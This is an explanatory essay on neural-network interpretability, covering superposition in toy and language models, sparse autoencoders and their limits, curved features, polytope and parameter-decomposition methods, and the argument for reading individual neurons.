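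The limit is much stricter if the readout has to be right for every combination of active features. In the pentagon, activating features 2 and 5 falsely raises the readout for feature 1, because both overlap positively with it, and the same problem can occur in any number of dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that the number of active features can then be at most on the order of √d. When the directions all overlap by the same amount and n is much larger than d, the exact limit is about half of √d, or 32 features in 4,096 dimensions. Their guarantee for random directions is weaker, covering any combination of up to three active features when there are 100,000 features in the same space.

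Features in real text occur together in patterns, rather than at random or in the worst possible combinations, and training can arrange the features to suit those patterns. When Elhage and colleagues gave their toy networks correlated features, the networks stored them at right angles if there was room and side by side if there was not. In the pentagon, side-by-side pairs are the only pairs the readout gets right. If features never occurred together, the networks tended to place them in opposite directions, where the overlap is harmless.

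Better readouts also reduce the width needed to recover features. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear readout that works for every combination of k features needs a width that grows almost as fast as k². Methods that search for the smallest set of features that explains h need a width that grows only in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. A researcher can run such a search, but the next layer of the network starts with a dot product and a threshold, so it may be unable to use everything the researcher can recover.

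### From storing features to computing with them

A network has to compute new features from existing ones as well as store them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues also tested whether it can do this in superposition. They trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features, which now ranged from −1 to 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a feature with its own neurons needs two of them, so 40 neurons could serve only 20 features separately. When the features were dense, each neuron represented one feature, but when they were sparse enough, the network handled more features than it had neurons, and many neurons represented several.

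These neurons, unlike the units of the pentagon, apply a ReLU, so they form a privileged basis. Some represented a single feature, while others in the same network represented several, and the single-feature neurons tended to represent the most important features. At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had one large weight for a primary feature and smaller weights for secondary ones. The primary feature caused almost all of their strongest activations, while a mixture of features caused the weaker ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that researchers had reported the same pattern in language models. A researcher who looked only at top-activating examples would call such a neuron monosemantic.

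The network also learned ways to control the interference. In one arrangement, a neuron had input weights of 2 and −½ for two features and output weights of ½ and 2. Ignoring signs, each feature reaches its own output at the right size, since 2 × ½ and ½ × 2 are both 1. The first feature leaks into the second feature's output at four times its size, while the second leaks into the first's at a quarter of its size. A separate neuron subtracts the large leak, and the ReLU at the output sets any negative result to zero.

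*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) gives a more general account, called feature channel coding, of how such a computation could work. A feature's code is a set of neurons that all receive positive weights from every input the feature depends on. To compute "x₃ and x₁₁", each neuron in the code computes ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − b), which is positive only if both inputs are on. Codes for different features share neurons, so each neuron is polysemantic. But any two codes share only a few neurons, which means the whole set of active neurons can identify the feature.

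They then trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons to detect whether at least one of eight specific pairs of inputs was on. Its raw weights looked meaningless. But when they put the columns for paired inputs side by side and kept only the neurons that count towards a "yes", the two columns in each pair were nearly identical. Inputs 3 and 11, for example, both had positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Neuron 4 also served three other pairs, so it was impossible to tell from its activation alone which pair was on.

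Inputs 3 and 4 are not a pair, but their codes share neurons 0 and 4, so turning both inputs on activates those two neurons. Two neurons give a weaker signal than six, which helps prevent a false "yes". Neurons that count towards a "no" also help. One of them, neuron 3, has positive weights from inputs 3 and 4, so it fires strongly and cancels the false signal. Inputs 3 and 11 are a real pair, and neuron 3's weights from them have opposite signs, so it stays mostly inactive when both are on.

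Adler and colleagues recovered the hidden formula from the first layer's weights alone. They took the absolute value of every weight and matched each input with the one whose column was most strongly correlated with its own. This identified almost every pair correctly whenever the network had enough training data to learn the task well. The result qualifies the earlier conclusion that weights are hard to read once neurons share features, because comparing columns can reveal structure that is hard to see row by row. The comparison is much easier here, though, because each column belongs to a known input variable. Most of their networks had a single hidden layer and learned only logical formulas, and their method for deeper networks is still preliminary.

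This network had 16 neurons for eight pairs, so each pair could have had its own. Adler and colleagues suggest that training arrives at overlapping codes because there are many more of them than separate ones, so a mixed neuron does not by itself prove a shortage of neurons. Sharing neurons also added little capacity in their experiments. When each condition depended on four inputs, training errors began to appear once the number of conditions reached the number of hidden neurons, whether that was 16, 32 or 64.

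Theory also implies that a layer can compute fewer features than it can store. The number of yes-or-no features it can store grows exponentially with its width, d. For one family of logical tasks, Shi and colleagues report that the number it can compute grows no faster than d²/log d, which is still far more than one per neuron.

### Evidence from language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for both kinds of neuron in real language models. They studied seven models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using sparse probes, which are linear classifiers limited to at most k neurons. A feature that can be predicted from one neuron may have its own neuron, while a feature that requires several may be in superposition.

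Their example of superposition is the phrase "social security", which means something different from its two words taken separately. They tested 21 such compounds and, for each one, found individual neurons that fired on the full phrase and hardly at all when either word appeared without the other. On a wider range of text, these neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases, so they were not dedicated detectors. For one neuron in the smallest model, 16 of the 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens came from the same fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe", and these did not reveal what else it fired on.

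Three of the neurons that fire on "social security" are in the same layer. Each fires more strongly on some other phrases, but those phrases differ from neuron to neuron. Adding the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the text. Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition across neurons in a real language model.

Two-word phrases are close to the ideal case for the theory. Only one can end at any given token, so these features are never active together and the readout avoids the kind of interference that features 2 and 5 of the pentagon cause. The theory also predicts large input weights combined with negative biases, which suppress weak interference. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers.

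A sum of three neurons might also detect a feature because that feature combines three simpler ones, each with its own neuron. For example, a model might represent living female footballers through separate neurons for "living", "female" and "footballer", and a probe would need all three. Gurnee and colleagues call this composition and warn that a sparse probe can't easily distinguish it from superposition. Composition explains the "social security" case less well, because those neurons respond to many unrelated phrases instead of each representing one simpler feature.

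The same study also found neurons that seemed to respond to a single feature, mostly in the middle layers. One fires on French text, and another fires on the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages that use the word. To test the French neuron, the researchers fixed its activation at zero. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, this raised the prediction error on French by 8% and left the error on other languages almost unchanged. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, removing one neuron raised the error by only 0.2%.

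The phase change could explain why the two kinds of feature differ. "French" stays active for a whole document and co-occurs with every other feature in it, so overlap would cause constant interference, and it is important enough to justify its own neuron. Even so, Gurnee and colleagues say it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron is monosemantic. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and a random sample could easily miss a rare second feature.

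The two findings support claims of different strength. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. At the lowest level, the activations carry some statistical information about the feature. At the highest, an account of the feature predicts how the network's internals and behaviour would respond to changes it was not fitted to. The three-neuron sum is near the bottom, since a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. The French result is higher, at least in the small model, because it includes an intervention. In the largest model the effect was 0.2%, so it is unclear how much the model's handling of French depends on that neuron.

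Much of the work since 2023 has tried to estimate the superposed directions themselves, often with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions at a time. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also cite some evidence from weights, a 2025 finding that weight matrices in models such as GPT-2 resemble the evenly spread, overlapping arrangements that their theory favours. This is what superposition would look like, but it doesn't show which features, if any, the directions represent.

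### What the case assumes

The first assumption is that features are directions and that their contributions add together. Elhage and colleagues argue that this format suits networks because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction with a single dot product, whereas a feature in a more complicated format would take several layers to extract. They also cite the arithmetic of word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". More recent work has found features with a richer geometry than a single direction. Ivanitskiy and colleagues acknowledge this but expect sums of a few directions to remain useful for describing such features locally.

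The second assumption, sparsity, is plausible for names, phrases and specific objects. Elhage and colleagues note, for example, that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King. Sparsity is less plausible for broad properties such as language or topic. The case for sharing neurons also depends on an idle neuron using as much computation as an active one. Mixture-of-experts models avoid some of this computation by switching on only some blocks of neurons for each token, so Elhage and colleagues expected them to have less superposition.

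Finally, the network must be able to tolerate some errors. In the toy models, the overlaps between features let an attacker disturb one feature through small changes to many others. When Elhage and colleagues constructed such attacks, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. They were hesitant to say how far this explains similar weaknesses in real networks. Training the toy models to resist the attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training against attacks 80% as large as the input.

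## Reading superposed features with trained dictionaries

Elhage and colleagues could look up the feature directions in their toy networks, but researchers studying a language model have only its activations. From these, they must work out which directions carry features and which features are active on a given input. Statisticians call this dictionary learning. The aim is to find a large set of directions, the dictionary, such that every data point is close to a weighted sum of only a few of them. Interpretability researchers mostly use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for this.

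### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a second, much simpler network that researchers train after the model itself is finished. They run the model on a large amount of text, record the activations of one layer at every token, and use each list of activations, x, as a training example. The encoder turns x into a longer list, z:

z = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

The entries of z are the activations of the SAE's own units, or latents. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from them:

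x̂ = W_d z + b_d

Column i of W_d is the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

L = |x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where m is the number of latents. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which puts a price of λ on every unit of activation. Without it, the SAE could spread each x over thousands of latents, and its directions would have no reason to line up with features. Researchers also have to control the length of the columns of W_d, since otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the activations tiny and the columns long.

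For a single latent, the encoder's formula is

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

where eᵢ is row i of W_e. This is the formula for a neuron, with the model's activations as the input. A latent is therefore also a thresholded template, and people who read latents and people who read neurons are looking for the same kind of unit. They disagree about whose units to read: the ones that the model computes with, or the ones in another network trained on the model's activations. An SAE can have as many latents as the researcher can afford, and its training rewards sparsity directly. But the model runs without it, so a latent can describe the activations accurately without corresponding to anything that the model uses.

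Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, chose sparse autoencoders partly because they are limited in power. Their encoder uses only dot products and thresholds, which makes it about as powerful as an MLP layer, so the model can probably extract any feature that the encoder can.

The sparsity penalty makes every activation too small. If a single latent represents a feature present at strength a, training minimises (a − z)² + λz, where z is the latent's activation, and the best value is z = a − λ/2. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k highest-scoring latents for each input, a rule called TopK. A latent then has no fixed threshold, so the same score can activate it on one token but not on another, depending on how the other latents score.

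### Filters in the encoder, patterns in the decoder

Each latent has two directions, its row in the encoder and its column in the decoder. They differ because, in Haufe's terms, the encoder row is a filter and the decoder column is a pattern.

Suppose a layer of two neurons stores two features along

d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8)

If only feature 2 is active, at strength 1, then x = (0.6, 0.8). Using d₁ as the template for feature 1 gives a score of 0.6, all of it interference. The template e₁ = (1, −0.75) gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and it still gives 1 when only feature 1 is active. The template for feature 2 is (0, 1.25). When both features are active at strength 1, x = (1.6, 0.8) and both templates give 1. The decoder still needs d₁ and d₂, because those are the vectors the features add to x. The cosine between e₁ and d₁ is 0.8.

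When there are more features than neurons, no template can cancel all the other features, so the encoder can only reduce their interference and use the bias to suppress what is left. Neel Nanda, who replicated the main results of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model, found a median cosine of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. Researchers should therefore use the encoder to study what makes a latent fire and the decoder to study what the feature does to later layers.

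### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-block transformer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and focused on one with 4,096. One of its latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5.

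The latent misses some Arabic text, but its activity correlates at 0.74 with a statistical score for Arabic script. Removing its contribution from the layer made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When the researchers held the latent at its highest recorded value, the model generated text that fitted the interpretation. These effects are better evidence than the activations alone, because the SAE's training doesn't use the model's output. In a second transformer trained from a different random start, another SAE had a latent whose activity correlated with the first one's at 0.91.

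No single neuron is equivalent to the Arabic latent. The latent's direction has weights of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the neuron that most closely tracks the latent fires on a mixture of non-English languages. In Nanda's replication, 92% of the latents had directions spread over more than ten neurons, and only 4% were close to a single neuron. Bricken and colleagues studied the Arabic latent and a few others closely because they were easy to test, so their results show that such latents exist, but not that they are typical.

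In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

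A latent from the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations occur on references to the bridge, in several languages and in photographs, although the SAE's training data contained only text. It also activates more weakly on other bridges and nearby tourist attractions. When the researchers held the latent at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

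Another latent fires on errors in computer code. It responds to division by zero, to invalid inputs, and to a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in English prose. Forcing it on made the model produce an error message for correct code. Forcing it to a large negative value on faulty code made the model give the output the code would have produced without the bug.

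Interventions like these show that a direction can control behaviour in a way that matches its description. They are weaker evidence about what the model does normally, because ten times the maximum is far outside the range the later layers usually operate in. Templeton and colleagues also switched off single latents that were active at their ordinary strength. When the model had to continue "John feels" after a sentence in which John asks to be alone, the two latents with the largest effect on the answer "sad" were a sadness latent and a latent for wanting to be alone.

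As in the small model, few latents closely matched a single neuron. In a random sample, 82% of latents had a correlation of 0.3 or less with their best-matching neuron in any earlier layer.

### The same comparison in vision models

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested with human volunteers whether dictionary directions are easier to read than neurons. They used 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that did not, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

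For each neuron, the researchers also built a matching dictionary direction. They took the 300 images that activated the neuron most, learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. They learned the directions with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of activations as the product of two tables without negative entries. This method suits ReLU layers, whose activations are never negative.

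| Model | Correct answers, neurons | Correct answers, dictionary directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The dictionary directions were easier to read than the neurons in both models. ResNet50 looks very slightly less readable than VGG16 when the comparison uses neurons, though a gap this small could easily be chance. It is significantly more readable when the comparison uses dictionary directions. An earlier study by Zimmermann and colleagues, which used neurons and an automated judge, scored VGG16 at 89.3% and ResNet50 at 87.4%.

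Colin and colleagues attribute the reversal to superposition. They scored how closely each dictionary direction d lines up with a single neuron, using

(√p − |d|₁/|d|₂) / (√p − 1)

where p is the number of neurons, |d|₁ the sum of the entries' absolute values and |d|₂ the ordinary length. The score is 1 for a direction along one neuron and 0 for one spread evenly over all of them. ResNet50 averaged 0.40 and VGG16 0.45, so ResNet50's directions are more spread out. That fits the explanation, but two models are too few to establish it, and a direction can also involve several neurons because it combines several simpler features. The experiment does show that a ranking of models by the readability of their neurons may not survive a change of basis.

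### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly. One way to judge the error is to replace the activations with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. Researchers often compare this with the effect of setting the activations to zero. By that measure, Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the MLP layer's contribution in their small model, and their largest dictionary recovered 94.5%.

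The measure overstates the quality of a reconstruction when zeroing the activations greatly increases prediction error. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, a large OpenAI model, and it scored 98.2%. But with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. If zeroing the layer raises the prediction error from 2 to 10, for example, a score of 98.2% still leaves an increase of 0.14, and large models need a great deal of extra training to reduce their error by that much. Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at only one layer, so using SAEs to describe the whole model could lose more.

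Rare features make up some of the missing part. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept had a latent depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training data. As a rule of thumb, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents. The dictionary with 34 million latents had only about 12 million working ones, because the rest never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of such dead latents to 7% in their SAE for GPT-4. Templeton and colleagues thought finding all of Sonnet's features with these methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet itself.

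A reconstruction can preserve a concept that has no latent of its own. In their example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, even though a researcher looking for a New York City latent would not find one.

Some of the error may also come from something other than features. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to reconstruction error against dictionary size, and it fitted much better when they assumed that some error would remain however large the dictionary became. They suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, or structure that an SAE can't represent.

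### Latents that split, absorb one another or fail to reappear

The features that an SAE finds depend on the size of its dictionary. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Bricken and colleagues saw the same splitting with base64, a format that encodes data as letters and digits. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, and their dictionary of 4,096 had three. One of the three responds more to letters and another more to digits. The third, which looked arbitrary at first, responds to base64 strings that encode ordinary text.

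The third latent is a good argument for larger dictionaries, since it revealed a distinction nobody had thought of. But if the features depend on how many latents the researcher picks, it is hard to say which dictionary contains the model's own features. Bricken and colleagues reply that similar features lie close together and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster, so on this view the exact number of latents matters little.

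That reply does not cover absorption, in which a general latent fails to activate on some inputs that contain its feature. Chanin and colleagues described it in *A is for Absorption* (2024). For example, a latent for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a separate latent for "short" also represents its first letter. The sparsity penalty explains why. If the two features are at right angles and both have strength 1, representing them with two latents incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single latent along their combined direction reconstructs the same activations with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. Since "short" always starts with S, the reconstruction loses nothing. But a person who reads the general latent will wrongly conclude that the model has not registered the first letter of "short".

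The Arabic latent has similar-looking gaps. In the examples Bricken and colleagues examined, it failed to fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different Arabic latent fired instead. In 2025, Bussmann and colleagues proposed one remedy, the Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls. Its training requires the first few latents to give a reasonable reconstruction by themselves, then requires the same of a larger group that includes them, and so on. General latents then have to cover their whole category, because the small groups have no specialised latents to fill the gaps.

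Dictionaries also change between runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs. TopK dictionaries were less stable than those trained with the older penalty. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be taken for a complete list of what the model uses. A latent that reappears across runs, like the Arabic one, is more likely to be a feature of the model.

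### Tests with known features and random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and trained four current types of SAE with 3,200 latents each. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three types recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

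When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Another type of SAE, which limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs rather than for each input, recovered 3 of 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance. The data therefore contained enough information to find the features, but the other SAEs learned different directions that reconstructed the activations fairly well.

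The test is severe because the interference noise, √(k/d), is 0.45 for 20 active features in 100 dimensions. A threshold of 0.5 is only about 1.1 standard deviations from the noise-free values, so a plain readout would make frequent mistakes even with the correct directions. Real models are much wider, and their SAEs may do better. But nobody can check whether an SAE has found the true features of a real model, and the experiment shows that explained variance is a poor substitute for that check.

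In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, while keeping part of each SAE at or near its random initial values. They froze the decoder directions in one version and the encoder's templates in another. In a third, they let the decoder directions move but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its initial direction. They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on four standard measures.

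| Measure | Partly random baselines | Fully trained SAEs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Identifying concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The baselines are less random than they sound, so comparing trained SAEs with them doesn't show that the trained SAEs learn almost nothing. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with any other direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is far above the chance level of about 0.02 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. When only the decoder is fixed, the encoder can still learn good templates, and interpretability scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Korznikov and colleagues conclude more narrowly that current measures are not enough to show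 that an SAE has found meaningful features.

### Readable latents in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the model instead of the SAE. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same average size and spread, then trained SAEs on the activations of both the trained and the random models. If readability is a sign of learned features, the SAE latents for the random models should be unreadable, because those models have learned nothing.

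Heap and colleagues scored the latents by having a language model write a description of each one from examples. The same language model then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in passages activated the latent. The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model tested, but in the smallest model they were noticeably lower for random weights. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that the model being tested received no consistent input. Scores then fell almost to chance.

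The control result may arise because text is sparse before any network processes it, since each position holds one token out of tens of thousands. If the input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, a sum of the same few features along new directions. An SAE can recover those features, and a latent that fires on every occurrence of one word is easy to describe.

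The latents of the random models were mostly of this kind. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models, which suggests more abstract features, but stayed low throughout in random models. Bricken and colleagues found much the same in 2023 when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model. Many of the resulting latents fired on a single token, and they found the others hard to interpret.

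The defence of SAEs therefore relies on more than readability. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture learned features in trained models, and that their result concerns the average scores. They also cite work on chess models in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A latent that responds to code errors in three programming languages, and changes the model's output when forced on, is hard to explain by the input tokens alone. But testing a latent this way takes effort, and researchers have done it for only a tiny fraction of the millions they have published.

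### Features that one template can't read

All of this assumes that a feature is a direction, with a single number for its strength. Some properties don't fit that format. The days of the week repeat, so a natural way to represent them is as seven points around a circle, which takes two dimensions:

h = (cos φ, sin φ)

where φ is the angle of the day. A latent or neuron with a template at angle θ has a score of cos(φ − θ), and it fires when that score is above its threshold. Whatever the threshold, it responds to an arc of the circle.

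Neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.62. A template that points at Monday also fires on Sunday and Tuesday if its threshold is 0.5, but only on Monday if its threshold is 0.7. Seven latents of the second kind would identify each day correctly, but their separate descriptions would not show that the days form a cycle, or that the model could get from Monday to Wednesday by a rotation.

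An SAE can reconstruct the whole circle with only four latents, pointing right, left, up and down, with at most two active at once. None of the four would represent a day. This solution also has a higher sparsity penalty than one with more latents. Halfway between two neighboring directions, the two active latents add 1.41λ to the loss, while a single latent pointing there would add λ. A large dictionary therefore tends to cover the circle with many latents, each active on a short arc.

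For a quantity that varies continuously around a circle, a dictionary with one active latent at a time needs about 32 latents to keep the error below 10% and about 315 to keep it below 1%. For a quantity that varies over the surface of a sphere, it needs at least 400 and 40,000. Bricken and colleagues suggested in 2023 that curved features might explain why latents keep splitting as dictionaries grow. If so, the splitting has no natural end, and the model has no well-defined number of features.

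Engels, Liao and colleagues found such circles in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024). They grouped the latents of existing SAEs by similar decoder directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In some reconstructions from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year lay in order around a circle.

The order of the seven points on the circle and the way models use them both suggest that the points aren't separate features in superposition, as the five in the pentagon are. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "two days from Monday" and changed the position on the circle to that of a different day. The answers shifted accordingly, which is evidence that the models compute with the circle.

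### Groups, regions and parameters

The simplest response is to keep the SAE and read its latents in groups, as Engels and colleagues did. A group can show a shape that no single latent shows. Grouping also makes splitting less troublesome, because the eleven San Francisco latents can count as one family. Choosing the groups is difficult because decoder directions can be close together for other reasons, such as similar effects on the output. The base64 latents for letters and digits predict nearly the same next tokens, and Bricken and colleagues suspect that this is why their directions are similar. A cluster therefore needs an intervention like the one on weekdays before anyone can call it a single feature.

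*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more radical change, which is to describe a network by regions of its input space, called polytopes, instead of by directions. In a layer with ReLU, each neuron's threshold is a flat boundary in the input space, with the neuron active on one side and silent on the other. Together, these boundaries divide the space into polytopes. Within a polytope, the set of active neurons doesn't change, so the layer only multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant.

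This view handles two cases that are hard to describe with directions. Two inputs can point the same way but differ in strength, and the layer can treat them differently if a boundary lies between them. A curved feature can be described as passing through a series of regions. But in thousands of dimensions there are far too many regions to list. Even in a plane, three neurons can create 7 regions and forty can create 821. Researchers would have to group the regions by what they have in common, which brings back the problem of finding features. The regions are also only approximate for most current language models, because smooth functions such as SiLU have no sharp boundaries.

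The third proposal is to decompose the model's parameters, its weights and biases, instead of its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for components that add up to the original parameters:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

Training also pushes the components to be simple, and to be such that only a few are needed for any particular input and removing the rest leaves the output nearly unchanged. The simplest possible component of a weight matrix has the form u vᵀ, which takes the dot product of the input with v and writes the result along u. The vector v is again a template, but here it is part of the model's own weights.

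The approach avoids one weakness of SAEs. A dictionary of activations can reflect the structure of the text, as the random transformers showed, whereas the components here have to add up to the parameters of the network that processes the text. A component can also extend over several layers, which an SAE trained on one layer can't represent. In its first tests, the method recovered the known features of Elhage and colleagues' toy model, but it required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Later in 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published a more scalable version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, which they tested on somewhat larger toy models, still far smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet.

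## The case that a network's own neurons are readable

Parameter decomposition works with a model's weights, but researchers still have to search for the components inside them. In an older approach, researchers start with the parts the network already has, its neurons, and try to describe them one at a time.

### From the brain to image classifiers

In 1959 the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that single neurons in a cat's visual cortex responded to a bar of light at one angle and much less when the bar was turned. In 1972 Horace Barlow used results like this to propose a general theory, which he called a neuron doctrine. In this theory, perception depends on a small number of active neurons out of a very large population, each standing for a pattern about as complex as the meaning of a word. The theory doesn't need a "grandmother cell", a single neuron that stands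 for one particular person, because several active neurons can describe a person together, much as several words can.

Researchers soon found readable neurons in artificial networks too. In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues trained a network on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos and found a neuron that responded to human faces. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a model to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and one of its units tracked whether the review was favourable.

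The best-studied readable neurons are the curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. Cammarata, then at OpenAI, described them with several colleagues in 2020 and 2021. Each detector responds to curves facing a particular direction. When the researchers rotated a curve, one detector's response faded as another's grew. They worked out from the weights how earlier neurons combine to detect a curve, then wrote weights by hand that produced similar detectors.

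Even in the early layers, examining neurons one at a time misses some readable features. Gorton (2024) found such features by training sparse autoencoders on these layers. Some neurons that researchers had been unable to interpret contributed to these features.

Results from language models were much less encouraging. Cammarata recalls that when Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons of their one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron got 0 out of 14, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which takes no side on whether neurons or learned features are the better unit, says the field also moved on from neurons because lists of them came with no stated threshold and the readings did not carry over from one study to the next.

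### Why features might line up with neurons

Because the function f acts on each neuron separately, training has a reason to line features up with neurons.

Suppose a layer of two ReLU neurons has to pass on two features, A and B. If each feature has its own neuron, A gives scores of (1, 0), B gives (0, 1), and both together give (1, 1). ReLU leaves all three unchanged. Now suppose the features lie along the diagonals, with A at (0.71, 0.71) and B at (0.71, −0.71). These directions are also at right angles, so a linear readout of the scores before ReLU would recover both features perfectly. But A and B together give (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. B alone at double strength gives (1.41, −1.41), which ReLU also turns into (1.41, 0), so later layers can't distinguish the case where A was present from the case where it wasn't.

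A large positive bias on both neurons would prevent this by keeping them above their thresholds. But then the thresholds would have no effect, and the layer would only do linear arithmetic. The gated neurons of current language models have no sharp threshold, but they still multiply two scores neuron by neuron, so rotating the scores changes their result too.

This encourages readable neurons but does not guarantee them. The 40 neurons that Elhage and colleagues trained to compute absolute values also had ReLUs, yet many represented several features once the features were sparse enough.

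A neuron's effect on the rest of the model is simpler than its response to the input. Whatever made the neuron fire, later layers receive the same output column, scaled by the neuron's activation, which can be positive or negative. Two inputs that look unrelated to a person may therefore activate the same neuron because the same contribution is useful for both.

In a passage from his essay quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Cammarata says that he used to think of neurons as nouns, such as "car" or "curve", and now thinks of them more as control flow. On this view, what matters about a neuron is what it lets through and what it keeps out.

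Reading neurons directly also has practical advantages. It doesn't require training a second network, whose errors or random starting weights could affect the result. A researcher can remove a neuron to test what it does, and can repeat the reading on other inputs or at another stage of training, as *Calibrated concept profiles* points out. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations often produce different sets of features, whereas everyone who studies a particular model works with the same neurons.

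### Recursive generalization

Neurons often respond to things that look unrelated, and a defence of the neuron basis has to explain why. In his essay of 15 October 2026, Cammarata contrasts two explanations that he helped propose. One is superposition, in which a network puts unrelated things in the same neuron because they rarely occur together. The other is generalization, in which things share a neuron because they are similar. He now thinks that generalization explains nearly all of what researchers have seen, and that networks don't switch to a different way of learning when they run short of neurons.

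He calls the process recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern, then picks up related patterns during training, each of which can lead to more. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy". It came to detect "diy" also, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was small, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture.

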